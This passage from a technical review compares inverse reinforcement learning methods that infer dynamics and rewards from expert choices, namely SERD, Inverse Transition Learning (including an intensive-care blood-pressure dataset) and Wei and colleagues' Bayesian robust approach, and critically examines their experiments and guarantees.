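One restriction was the small number of reward features. None of them represented forest, so the reward function could penalize forest only through its brightness. Brightness also varies between roads and grass, where the dynamics are identical, so the expert's choices there help the learner estimate the weight on brightness. Once that estimate is good, increasing the penalty for dark forest cells would worsen predictions about roads and grass. If the expert avoids forest more than its darkness accounts for, the learner has to explain the difference through the dynamics.

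The other restriction was that all cells of one terrain shared the same dynamics. A separate model for every cell and action would have needed about 10,000 parameters instead of 45, and the learner could have explained each avoided cell by estimating that this particular cell was difficult to cross. With shared dynamics, every observed move in the forest was evidence about the same move in all forest cells. A wrong estimate also affected the predictions of the expert's behavior wherever the expert could have entered the forest.

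These restrictions were correct because Herman and colleagues built the world that way. They did not add a reward feature for forest. With one, the learner could explain the expert's avoidance of forest as dislike, and would then rely more on the outcomes of the expert's few moves there.

### Two explanations and one answer

Herman's dissertation includes a smaller example in which the demonstrations fit more than one explanation. In state 1, an expert can take action a or b, and always takes a, which leads to state 2 with probability 2/3. The expert cannot return from state 2. The expert may want to reach state 2 and b is less likely to lead there, or the expert may want to stay in state 1 and b is more likely to lead away from it. In an informal survey, most people assumed that the expert wanted to reach state 2.

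Herman ran both methods on 5,000 sets of demonstrations. The conventional method used a uniform prior for the untried action b, giving it a 1/2 probability of reaching state 2, so it always inferred that the expert preferred state 2. SERD produced different explanations on different runs. Herman sees this as an advantage because it reveals an ambiguity that someone who knows the environment can resolve. But a user who runs SERD only once will get one explanation and no sign that there is another.

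When several explanations fit equally well, the one the learner chooses can depend on the units of its parameters. Suppose the learner in the bridge example starts with both the failure probability f and the dislike of the bridge at zero, then adjusts both by gradient ascent after seeing the detour. A unit of f lowers the bridge's value by 10 points and a unit of dislike lowers it by 1, so each step changes f ten times as much as dislike. The increase in f then accounts for 99% of the bridge's loss of value. If the learner measures failure in percentage points instead, a unit of failure lowers the value by only 0.1 points, and dislike accounts for 99% of the loss. The expert's choice is the same in both cases. Observed crossings or a justified prior would reduce this dependence on units, but a better optimiser alone would not identify the true explanation.

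### When better predictions come with worse dynamics

The companion paper models the expert differently, as someone who calculates the best possible values correctly but makes random errors in acting on them. When Herman first fitted this model without an informative prior, it predicted the expert's choices on the first map better than the other methods did. However, its estimate of the dynamics was worse, and it did poorly on the second map. The program had adjusted its estimated dynamics for the rarely observed forest moves to fit the expert's choices better.

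Adding priors solved the problem. The priors on the feature weights and the expert's randomness discouraged extreme values, and the prior on the dynamics favoured spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes. With these priors, the method beat both alternatives on both maps. The prior on the dynamics happened to suit this world, because the true outcomes of a forest move are close to evenly spread. It would be less helpful where untried actions have highly predictable outcomes.

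The maximum causal entropy version did not need such a prior on the satellite map. Herman suggests that this is because its gradient accounts for all the actions a stochastic expert might take later, whereas the other version's gradient accounts for only the best one. Considering more of the map seems to make overfitting less likely.

In both satellite experiments, the simulated experts chose actions by the same rule that SERD used to interpret them. Herman later tested the maximum causal entropy version with human demonstrators, who steered a robot through a simulated hallway full of pedestrians. The shortest route ran diagonally across the hallway, but all the demonstrators kept to the right and moved with the crowd. They might have been following a social rule, which belongs in the reward, or avoiding slow progress against the crowd, which belongs in the dynamics. The learner could represent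 both explanations because its reward features included the rule and it had separate transition models for moving with the crowd, against it and across it, as well as for standing still.

With up to 20 demonstrations for training, SERD predicted new human demonstrations better than the conventional methods, including when the robot started from a different part of the hallway. Herman also reports that SERD learned more accurate dynamics than counting alone. He had penalised departures from the counted dynamics to prevent overfitting. Among the penalties he tried, stronger ones always made the dynamics more accurate, but with larger sets of demonstrations they did not improve the predictions of people's choices. He suggests that people do not choose exactly as the model assumes. He then set the penalty by how well SERD predicted choices, accepting that this might make the dynamics less accurate.

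This matters when the main goal is a better world model. If the assumed model of the expert is wrong, the learner can fit the expert's choices better by making its dynamics model less accurate. Testing only how well it predicts those choices would not reveal the error.

These experiments also tested SERD only on fairly small, discrete problems. The learner must solve the planning problem again for every state at each gradient step, and Herman and colleagues left continuous and partly hidden states to future work. Benac and colleagues still use SERD as a baseline in the 2026 version of their paper, with the reward already known. They object that its optimisation is slow, may stop at a local optimum, and offers no guarantees about the dynamics it learns. SERD favours dynamics that make the expert's actions more probable, but it does not require those actions to have higher values than the ones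 the expert avoided.

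## Inferring treatment effects from clinicians' choices in intensive care

In *Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) require the expert's actions to have higher values in the world model than the actions the expert avoided, which SERD does not. Among the world models that meet this requirement, their method, ITL, looks for the one closest to the observed outcomes. The learner knows the reward, the discount factor and all the states and actions, so it only has to learn the dynamics.

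ITL was developed with hospital care in mind. A clinician treating low blood pressure often regards several treatments as reasonable, without ranking them, and avoids the rest. A softmax model doesn't group treatments this way. If clinicians give one drug four times as often as another, the model assigns the first drug a value that is (log 4)/β higher, although the ratio might only reflect local habits or how the data were collected. ITL uses only which actions the expert took and which the expert avoided, not how often the expert took each one.

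### Two groups of actions

An action is valid in state s if its value is within ε of the best available:

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε has the same units as the reward. Benac and colleagues assume that the expert takes only actions valid under the true dynamics. This is the competence assumption with ε in place of β. At ε = 0 every choice is optimal, and a larger ε allows more varied and less effective choices.

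The learner treats the actions in the record as valid and all others in the same state as invalid. It then imposes two conditions on every state the expert visited:

- Gap constraint: Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≥ ε, for every action a that the expert took and every action b that the expert avoided.
- Closeness constraint: |Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ ε, for every two actions a and a′ that the expert took.

Suppose every action leads either to a goal worth 10 or to another state worth 0, with the same immediate reward. The discount factor is 0.95 and ε is 2. The expert always takes action a, which has reached the goal 60% of the time, so a is worth 0.95 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.7. Nobody has tried action b. If b reaches the goal with probability p, it is worth 9.5p, and the gap constraint requires 5.7 − 9.5p ≥ 2. So b can reach the goal at most 39% of the time, whereas smoothed counting would put p at 50%.

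The closeness constraint can override observed outcomes. Suppose the expert uses two actions equally often, and one has reached the goal 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their values differ by 3.8, which is more than the 2 points ε allows, so ITL moves the two probabilities to about 0.805 and 0.595. It would do this even after thousands of observations, because the constraint does not weaken as evidence accumulates.

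The constraints can also exclude the true dynamics when the expert is exactly as good as the method assumes. If three actions are worth 10, 8.1 and 7.9, again with ε = 2, an expert who takes only valid actions may use the first two and avoid the third. The gap constraint then requires the second action to be 2 points better than the third, when the real difference is 0.2. This problem doesn't arise where only one action is valid, since every other action is then more than ε worse.

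### A quadratic program, repeated

It is easy to check whether a model satisfies the constraints and hard to search for one that does, because each transition probability can affect the values of many states. The values of all states under a policy π are

V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ R_π

where T_π and R_π are the transition probabilities and rewards under that policy and I is the identity matrix. Because of the inverse, the average of two acceptable models can be unacceptable, and a search may get stuck.

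ITL avoids this by first calculating V from the counted dynamics and the expert's observed actions, then holding it fixed. Each action value is now a weighted sum of the unknown transition probabilities, so the constraints are linear. Among the models that satisfy them, ITL chooses the one that minimises

Σ N(s, a, s′) [T(s′ | s, a) − T_count(s′ | s, a)]²

where N(s, a, s′) is the number of times the record contains that transition and T_count is the smoothed counting estimate. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a local optimum.

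The solution changes the dynamics and therefore the values, so a constraint that held with the old values may fail with the new ones. ITL recalculates the values and checks whether the expert's actions have higher values than the avoided ones in every visited state. If any state fails, it keeps the existing constraints, adds new ones based on the new values, and solves the program again. For states outside the record, it uses the best policy under its latest estimate. The loop ends only when every visited state passes, so any model it returns meets this condition by construction.

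For an action nobody tried, N is zero for every next state, so the action's estimated probabilities have no effect on the quantity ITL minimises. In the example, p = 0, p = 0.2 and p = 0.39 are equally good solutions, and which one the learner gets depends on the solver. SERD would move p to zero, where the choice of action a is most probable, unless a prior or observed outcomes constrained p.

### Sampling by reflection

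Since many models can satisfy the constraints, Benac and colleagues also developed a Bayesian version that keeps a collection of them. It starts from the posterior distribution based on the observed transitions alone and removes every model that breaks a constraint.

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* did this by drawing models at random and discarding those that failed, and it assumed that the learner already had the expert's full policy. In larger problems almost every draw fails, so Benac and colleagues' 2026 version uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current model as a particle moving through the space of possible models. The particle gets a random momentum, and the slope of the posterior steers it towards more probable models.

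When a step breaks a constraint, the sampler reverses the part of the momentum m that points across the boundary:

m ← m − 2(m · n)n

Here n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. A particle with momentum (3, 4) that bounces off a boundary perpendicular to the first axis leaves with momentum (−3, 4). The sampler starts from the ITL solution so that its first model is acceptable, and it rejects any path that ends outside the permitted region. It rejects 20% to 60% of its proposals, compared with nearly 100% when models are drawn blindly.

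The prior strongly affects estimates for untried actions. The earlier version gave all values of p equal prior probability. If the chosen action's probability stays at 60%, removing every value above 0.39 lowers the average estimate of p from 0.50 to 0.19. The 2026 experiments add only 0.001 to each count. This prior also has an average of 0.50, but nearly all of its samples are close to 0 or 1, and the constraint leaves almost only those near 0. From the same expert choice, the learner would estimate that b sometimes works under the earlier prior, but almost never works under the 2026 prior.

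### The gridworld and the random worlds

The first test used a grid of 25 tiles with a goal worth 10 points in the far corner. Crossing a "soft wall" tile subtracted 5 points, and any other move subtracted 0.1. A move reached the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise landed on one of that tile's neighbours. The researchers then moved the soft wall and had the learner plan for the new rewards using the dynamics it had already estimated.

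Benac and colleagues also built ten random worlds with 15 states and five actions. Each action can lead to any of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities. The rewards decline from state 1 to state 15, and the new task reverses this order. They generated 100 sets of demonstrations for the gridworld and 50 for each random world. In about 40% of states, the simulated expert used more than one action.

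The table gives averages for five methods. "Sampling" is the Bayesian method without the constraints. An action counts as acceptable if it is valid under the true dynamics. The scores are shares of all states, including those missing from the demonstrations.

| | Counting | Sampling | SERD | ITL | Bayesian ITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gridworld** | | | | | |
| Acceptable action, original reward | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
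| Acceptable action, new reward | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Best action, original reward | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distance from true dynamics | 141.4 | 160.1 | 137.6 | 137.1 | 159.4 |
| Running time (seconds) | 0.01 | 8.65 | 117 | 0.32 | 14,384 |
| **Random worlds** | | | | | |
| Acceptable action, original reward | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Acceptable action, new reward | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
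| Best action, original reward | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Distance from true dynamics | 111.1 | 127.0 | 111.1 | 102.0 | 123.3 |
| Running time (seconds) | under 0.01 | 2.61 | 37 | 0.65 | 5,561 |

For the original reward, both versions of ITL chose far better actions than counting did. In the gridworld, ITL and SERD made almost equally good decisions, and ITL's clearest advantage was that it ran several hundred times faster. ITL's policies also did better on the worst datasets. In the worst 1%, they earned 104 points and SERD's earned 56, although with 100 datasets that is a single run. In the worst 5%, the averages were 109.7 and 108.8.

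ITL did much better than SERD in the random worlds, but the simulated experts chose actions by the two-group rule that ITL assumes, not the softmax rule that SERD assumes. This gave ITL the kind of advantage that SERD had on the satellite map.

### Better decisions from nearly the same dynamics

In the gridworld, ITL raised the share of acceptable decisions from 0.37 to 0.65 but reduced the distance from the true dynamics by only 3%. The distance is probably the sum of the absolute errors in all the transition probabilities, judging by the size of the figures. Its maximum is 2 for each of the 100 state-action pairs, or 200 in total. A uniform guess about an untried move in the middle of the grid has an error of 1.6, and most of these errors evidently remained after ITL.

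The constraints explain how both results can be true. The next-state probabilities for one action in the gridworld contain 24 independent numbers. The gap constraint limits only one weighted sum of them, the expected value of the next state. A learner can therefore find out that an untried move is worse than the expert's without finding out where it leads. Benac and colleagues prove that if the expert is fully optimal and the constraints hold in every state, the estimated dynamics have the same optimal policy as the true ones. Many very different sets of dynamics share an optimal policy, so the estimated dynamics can still be far from the true ones.

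Some of those decisions also require no knowledge of the dynamics. In a visited state, a program could choose an acceptable action by copying the expert, but the comparison did not include an imitation method. ITL can improve on copying only in unvisited states or when the reward changes. If the demonstrations visited half of the gridworld's states, ITL would be right in all of those by construction, so an overall score of 0.65 would mean that it was right in only 30% of the unvisited states.

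*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* separates these effects more clearly. Its test world had 15 ordinary states, and in three of them the expert was unsure which action was best. With 15 demonstrated episodes, the constrained method found the best action in 100% of the states where the expert always took the same action, compared with 65% for counting. Where the expert alternated between actions, it found the best one 53% of the time, against 44% for counting. With 300 episodes, the figures for the alternating states were 55% and 53%. The authors acknowledge that the constraints enforce the 100% score. The states where the expert alternated are therefore a better test of what the learner inferred for itself, and the improvement there was small.

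With the new rewards, the learner can no longer rely on the expert's ranking of the actions. In the gridworld, ITL chose acceptable actions in 51% of states, compared with 39% for counting, an improvement less than half as large as the one for the original reward. In the random worlds, the improvement almost disappeared, with 50% for ITL and 46% for counting. Reversing the rewards there makes most of the expert's old choices bad. A learner that knows only which actions the expert preferred can infer which ones to avoid, but it still has to choose among the remaining three or four.

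The Bayesian version did worse than counting on this task, scoring 0.38 against 0.46. It also did worse when the simulated expert was more consistent, scoring 0.34 against 0.42 in one set of experiments and 0.34 against 0.36 in another. Sampling without the constraints from the expert's choices scored only 0.31, so those choices did not cause the poor results. A more likely cause is the prior, which produces models in which each untried action almost always leads to one particular state. This would also explain why both sampling methods were further from the true dynamics than counting was.

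In the gridworld, the Bayesian version performed best of the five on both tasks. Benac and colleagues attribute this to the way it avoids repeated mistakes, such as walking into walls. The calculation took about four hours per dataset, compared with a third of a second for ordinary ITL.

### When the reward is partly unknown

Benac and colleagues also tried estimating the reward and the dynamics together. They added the squared difference between the estimated reward and a prior guess to the quantity ITL minimises. The guess was 10 points at the goal and zero everywhere else. To keep the constraints linear, the program calculates the values of later states from its previous estimates of the reward and dynamics.

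Knowing the full reward made almost no difference over 20 gridworld datasets. The learner chose acceptable actions in 73% of states with or without it, and the distance from the true dynamics was 132.5 with it and 132.8 without it. For the new reward, both versions scored 59%.

The prior guess already contained the goal's location and exact value. The learner was missing only the soft walls and the small penalty for moving, and the researchers did not report whether it found them. The method also does little to favor finding them, because it penalizes moving the reward away from the prior guess but not changing the estimated dynamics of an untried action. If the expert avoids a soft wall, the program can therefore explain this without penalty by estimating that the move leads somewhere bad.

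In the bridge example, the same rule would attribute the detour entirely to a weak bridge rather than to dislike if nobody had crossed. The experiment shows that good decisions in the gridworld don't require the full reward, but it doesn't test whether the learner can tell an unpleasant move from an unreliable one.

### Treating low blood pressure

The real data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, which provided about 100,000 transitions. They described each patient by an oxygen ratio, blood pressure, level of consciousness and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. They divided each measurement into two or three categories, which gave 36 states.

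The four possible actions were no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), a dose of intravenous fluid, or both. The reward starts at 60 and falls by 10 for each step into a worse category of oxygen, blood pressure or creatinine. The researchers chose this formula themselves and note that others could be equally valid. The new task removes oxygen from the reward. The researchers set ε at 5, half the reward lost when one measurement is one category worse for one time step.

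| | Counting | Sampling | SERD | ITL | Bayesian ITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action, original reward | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best action, original reward | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Constraints violated | 61 | 58 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable action, new reward | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Best action, new reward | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

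The perfect scores contain almost no information about patients, although they look like the study's strongest result. In the simulated worlds, the researchers could check each decision against the true dynamics. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so in the appendix the researchers instead check decisions against a list of acceptable treatments for each state. A treatment is on the list if clinicians gave it at least 5% of the times a patient was in that state.

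The appendix does not spell out the scoring, but the results suggest that the scores use the same list. When Benac and colleagues repeated the analysis with ε at 10 and 15, the score for counting stayed at 0.52. If they had judged acceptability by a difference in value, a wider tolerance should have admitted more treatments and raised that score.

ITL does not stop until the treatments on this list have higher values than all the others in every visited state. A policy that picks the highest-valued treatment must then pick one from the list, so it is guaranteed to score 1.0. The Bayesian version has the same guarantee because every model it keeps satisfies the constraints. Data from a hospital that consistently gave poor treatments would also produce a perfect score, provided some dynamics could make those treatments look good.

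The constraints do not rank the treatments on the list, so they do not guarantee the score for the best action. ITL's 0.51 is well above the 0.33 for counting, but in a state with two acceptable treatments, picking one at random would be right half the time. When the true dynamics are unknown, the most natural reading of "best" is the treatment clinicians used most often. If so, a program that copied clinicians' most common choice would score 1.0 on both measures.

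The results for the new reward are also hard to interpret, because no clinician in the database was treating patients with that goal. The score for counting again stays the same at all three values of ε, which suggests that the researchers used the original list here too. If so, ITL's 0.97 would mean only that its recommendations stayed within clinicians' usual practice after the goal changed, not that they were good treatments for the new goal.

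Nothing in SERD depends on ε, yet its score for acceptable actions was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.43 in the three analyses, and with the new reward it ranged from 0.16 to 0.68. This supports the complaint that SERD's search can stop at poor solutions. It also means that a single run is weak evidence of how well SERD would usually do.

Bayesian regret can be calculated for these patients without knowing the true dynamics. It measures how much value a policy planned for one sampled model would lose if another sampled model were correct. In the simulated worlds, lower regret was associated with better performance, so Benac and colleagues propose using it to predict when a new task will go well. For the hospital data at ε = 5, the regret was 2.49 with the original reward and 2.80 with the new one, consistent with their expectation that a new task should be less certain. At ε = 10 the order reversed, with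 0.55 for the original reward and 0.44 for the new one. These figures are difficult to compare because the two rewards have different ranges. More importantly, all the sampled models satisfy the same constraints, so they can agree closely even if a constraint is wrong.

The researchers also compared predictions for a treatment in a state where clinicians had never given it. The patient in this state has low blood pressure, a reduced oxygen ratio and very high creatinine, and the treatment is intravenous fluid. Counting gives each of the 36 possible next states the same probability. SERD puts all the probability on one state, as one would expect of a method that gains by making an avoided action look as bad as possible. ITL's forecast is nearly uniform, and its most probable states are ones in which blood pressure and creatinine improve or stay the same.

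Benac and colleagues reasonably find ITL's forecast more plausible than SERD's certainty. But they had no outcomes to check it against, and a clinician could learn little from a nearly uniform forecast about what fluid does to such a patient. The gap constraint limits only how good the outcome can be on average, so the ranking of individual states depends partly on how the program chooses the values that the constraint doesn't determine.

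### When an action is missing by chance

All of these inferences assume that the expert rejected any action missing from the record. This is often sensible when the record is large, but in a small record the expert may just not have taken the action yet. Suppose a clinician considers two treatments equally good and chooses between them at random. After three visits to a state, there is a 25% chance that one of the treatments is missing from the record. ITL would then require the missing treatment to be at least ε worse than the other, although they are equally good.

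ITL draws this conclusion equally strongly however many visits there are. In the two-state example, a single visit is enough for it to rule out the hypothesis that actions a and b are equally good. A softmax expert with β = 1 would choose a over b with probability 0.50 if they were equally good and 0.88 if b were worse by 2 points. Seeing the expert choose a once should raise the odds of the second hypothesis by a factor of only 1.8, and seeing it ten times in a row should raise them by a factor of about 290.

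The simulations may not have tested this weakness. According to the appendix, the researchers chose a share of the states and included every valid action in each, with ten observed outcomes per action in the gridworld and five in the random worlds. Any action missing from a covered state was therefore a bad one. But the main text describes short episodes, in which a good action could be missing by chance. If the appendix is right, coverage was low only because whole states were missing.

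The hospital data have the opposite problem. With about 100,000 transitions and 36 states, the average state has roughly 2,800 records, so a treatment that clinicians gave 130 times there would fall below the 5% threshold. ITL would count it as rejected and require it to be at least 5 points worse than every treatment on the list. A treatment given 150 times would instead have to be within 5 points of the others. Clinicians may have had good reasons for those 130 decisions that the four recorded measurements do not capture. A threshold is reasonable protection against recording errors and isolated mistakes, but it turns a small difference in how often clinicians used a treatment into a firm claim about how well it works.

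## Setting how far to trust the expert's model: a prior on accuracy

ITL's constraints are equally strict however much reason the learner has to trust the expert. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Wei, Zeng and colleagues, makes that trust adjustable with a number λ that represents how accurate they believe the expert's model of the world to be. Their method is for offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and can neither try actions nor consult a simulator. Most offline methods at the time worked in two steps, like the economists' estimator, so the expert's choices could not affect the dynamics model. Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the expert's subjective dynamics together so that those choices can affect it.

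### What λ does

The learner looks for the reward R and the subjective dynamics T_E that maximise

L = average of [log π(a | s; R, T_E) + λ log T_E(s′ | s, a)]

The average runs over the recorded steps, and π is the policy of a softmax expert with β = 1, reward R and world model T_E. The term in π is the choice evidence. The term in λ comes from a prior that favors beliefs that would have better predicted the outcomes of the expert's actions. This prior is unusual because it depends on the recorded outcomes. In effect, each observed transition counts λ times.

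Suppose an expert in the bridge example takes the bridge ten times and the detour ten times, and the bridge fails once. An expert with no special tastes would split the trips evenly only if it believed the bridge failed 40% of the time, which would make the two routes equally valuable. The observed rate is 10%. The estimate of the failure rate that maximises L is 40% at λ = 0.001, 38% at λ = 1, 22% at λ = 10 and 11% at λ = 100.

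This compromise disappears if the learner can also adjust the reward freely. A 10% failure rate and a dislike of 3 points explain the even split perfectly and also match the outcomes. This combination is the best solution for every λ above zero, so the expert's choices no longer affect the estimate of the bridge's failure rate.

Wei and colleagues prove the general version. If the learner changes its dynamics from T to T′, it can keep every action value and every choice probability the same by adding

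γ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

to the reward. More demonstrations in the same environment don't remove this freedom. The accuracy prior does so only for actions with recorded outcomes, because an untried action has no transitions for λ to weight. The authors claim only that the prior reduces the problem to some extent. Their proof also requires a reward that can take any value for each state and action. In SERD's satellite experiment the reward had only two features, so most of these compensating rewards were unavailable.

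### Why a weak prior produces wishful dynamics

When λ is small, the learner can explain the expert's choices by changing its model of where they lead. As in SERD, the learner fits the choices by raising the value of the expert's actions relative to the alternatives, and it can do this by adjusting its estimate of either the reward or the dynamics. If the expert walks north for no obvious reason, the learner can infer a reward to the north, or it can alter its model so that walking north leads somewhere it already considers good.

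The second kind of change produces wishful dynamics, in which the learner has altered the model so that the expert's actions lead to good states. Suppose the expert is walking between opposite corners of a 5×5 grid, which takes eight moves if diagonal moves are impossible. With a discount factor of 0.7, a reward eight moves away counts for about 6% of its full value. With diagonal moves, the goal would be four moves away and the reward would count for 24%. A model that wrongly allows diagonal moves therefore makes walking towards the goal look about four times as valuable.

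The penalty for this distortion depends on λ. Giving an observed move a probability of 1/2 instead of 1 reduces its log-probability by log 2, and the objective multiplies that reduction by λ. The distortion improves the objective only if it makes the expert's choices more probable by a factor of more than 2^λ for each such move. That factor is 1.0007 at λ = 0.001, 1.4 at λ = 0.5 and 1,024 at λ = 10.

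### Why a strong prior leads to worst-case planning

A strong prior prevents wishful thinking about the expert's actions, but it also makes the learner pessimistic about actions missing from the data. The reason becomes clear from rewriting the choice evidence. Substituting the equation for Q into the log-probability of a choice, Q(s, a) − V(s), gives

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = R(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(sₜ)

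where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state under the expert's supposed beliefs. Wei and colleagues multiply this by γᵗ and add up the steps. In a long record, the value terms after the start can be paired with the expected values from the steps before them:

Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ (E[V(s′)] − V(sₜ₊₁))

The last sum measures how far the beliefs attributed to the expert overestimate the value of what actually follows the expert's actions. With a weak prior, the learner can improve its fit by increasing this sum, which is how wishful dynamics arise. With a strong prior, the beliefs must predict the recorded outcomes accurately, so the sum averages close to zero.

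The dynamics then affect the fit only through V(s₀), the value of the best plan from the starting state, which enters with a minus sign. For a given reward, the learner improves its fit by finding dynamics that lower this value. The prior stops it from making the recorded actions lead to worse states, so it makes untried actions lead to worse states instead. It ends up planning against the worst dynamics compatible with what it has seen.

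In the original bridge example, the expert takes the detour once and nobody crosses the bridge. The detour is worth 4, so the log-probability of choosing it is 4 − V(s₀). If the bridge is safe, V(s₀) is 8.02 and the detour has a probability of 0.018. If the bridge always fails, V(s₀) is almost exactly 4 and the probability is 0.998. The best fit is therefore a bridge that always fails, although a failure rate of 60% would already explain the detour well.

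This pessimism is reasonable for a learner that only needs to do as well as the expert, but it gives a poor estimate of the bridge. A learner that can reach its new goal only by the bridge would plan as if the goal were unreachable.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent plans for the worst dynamics in a set. RAMBO, a 2022 method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, already trained dynamics models in this adversarial way for tasks with known rewards. Wei and colleagues derived the same behaviour from the assumption that the expert's model is accurate, without a separate penalty for entering uncertain states.

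The derivation is weaker if the reward is completely flexible, because the reward alone could then explain every choice and an exact solution would not favour bad dynamics. In their larger experiments, Wei and colleagues limited rewards to between −10 and 10 and penalised large weights in the reward network. These limits may therefore partly determine how pessimistic the dynamics become.

### The performance bound

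Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the learner's total discounted reward, J(learner), and the expert's:

|J(learner) − J(expert)| ≤ ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R_max √(2ε_T) / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_π is the average negative log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the expert's actions. The model error ε_T measures how badly the estimated dynamics predict real outcomes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated dynamics, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The bound assumes that the learner visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the expert does.

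That assumption is strong, because C is infinite if the learner does anything the expert never does. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, C = 2, R_max = 1 and a model error of only 0.0001, the dynamics term is about 420, although the two totals cannot differ by more than 200. The policy term is positive even when the learner copies a random expert perfectly. If the expert always chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, ε_π is 0.69 and the policy term is 69.

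The bound shows that errors in the dynamics can matter more over long horizons than errors in the policy, since they are divided by (1 − γ)² rather than 1 − γ. Wei and colleagues also conclude that methods such as SERD cannot in general perform well. That doesn't follow, because an upper bound only limits how badly a method can do.

### Impossible moves in a gridworld

Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ in a 5×5 grid like the one in the example above, with the same discount factor. Moves are deterministic, and the expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. They trained learners with λ set to 0.001, 0.5 and 10 on 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. They also trained a two-stage learner, which first fitted its dynamics to the transitions and then kept them fixed.

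They expressed the estimated reward as the probability that each cell is the target. The correct probability is 1 for the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere.

| | Two-stage | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the goal | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Probability on the goal and its three neighbours | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

All four learners gave the goal the highest probability, but only those with λ at 0.5 or 10 placed most of the reward around it. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 10 barely changed the reward.

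The researchers plotted 100 imagined trips for each learner, using its own policy and dynamics. The two-stage learner and the one with λ = 0.001 made many more diagonal moves than the others, and higher values of λ produced fewer. The two-stage learner's impossible moves went in fairly random directions, as expected if it didn't know the dynamics. When the learner had a weak prior, its impossible moves tended to point towards the goal, which is consistent with wishful dynamics.

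Imagined trips contain only the moves a learner chooses. A pessimistic model could produce few impossible moves because the learner avoids the actions it has modelled badly, so the plots can't show whether its model of those actions is correct.

Wei and colleagues say that the learner with λ = 0.001 corresponds roughly to SERD. That is a fair description of SERD's most general form, in which only the choices constrain the expert's beliefs. But in their experiment, Herman and colleagues set those beliefs equal to the true dynamics, so each observed transition counted once, which corresponds to λ = 1. That value lies between the two settings that worked well in the gridworld, so the poor result at λ = 0.001 is weak evidence about the version of SERD that Herman and colleagues tested.

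### Simulated robots

SERD's exact calculations are impractical when states and actions are continuous, so Wei and colleagues estimated the policy and gradients from simulated trajectories. One of their algorithms, BM-IRL, compares what happens in the model after the expert's actions with what happens after the learner's. The other, RM-IRL, is a version for large λ that needs less computation. It omits the changes that make the expert's actions look better and only lowers the value of the learner's simulated behaviour.

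They tested both in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Each learner had ten expert demonstrations and one of three larger sets of transitions of varying quality, which made nine settings. The dynamics update gave accuracy 100 times the weight of the adversarial part, equivalent to λ = 100. But when the adversarial part's weight was too small, the policy severely exploited errors in the model.

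At least one of the new algorithms outperformed the existing methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two. In the remaining setting, HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" transitions, both did clearly worse than ML-IRL, a two-stage method that penalises uncertain states. Wei and colleagues suggest that adversarial training became too conservative there because the transitions covered too little of the expert's behaviour.

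BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings, but its training was unstable and could alternate between near-optimal and mediocre performance. On Hopper with the "medium" transitions, its final scores varied widely, although its peak performance matched RM-IRL's. The researchers took the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning those methods, and averaged their own scores over five runs.

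These results were strong for 2023, but they are indirect evidence about world models. The learners got most of their information about the dynamics from the larger transition sets, not from the ten demonstrations. The scores also measure how well the final policy moved the body, and a policy can improve because its model is usefully pessimistic, even if the model is no more accurate.

### Offline methods since 2023

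Much of the offline work of 2025 and 2026 has tried to make reward inference depend less on a dynamics model, rather than using the expert's choices to correct one. Kang lists the need to estimate transitions among the limits of existing approaches. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proposes a gradient method that infers rewards without knowing the transition function. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) gives the learner a second dataset from a different policy and leaves the expert's data out of its dynamics estimate because their coverage is low. These methods avoid wishful dynamics, but they also cannot learn from an expert's detour that a bridge is weak.

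Other work plans for the worst case without inferring the dynamics from choices. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) trains an imitator against the worst transition model within a fixed distance of the original dynamics. If that distance were 0.1 and the learner initially thought the bridge was safe, the worst case would be a 10% chance of failure. In the method of Wei and colleagues, the modelled chance of failure for an uncrossed bridge can rise to 100%. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the world model to the policy, treating the two as players in a game where one moves first and the other responds. It criticises the usual uncertainty penalties as heuristics without formal guarantees.

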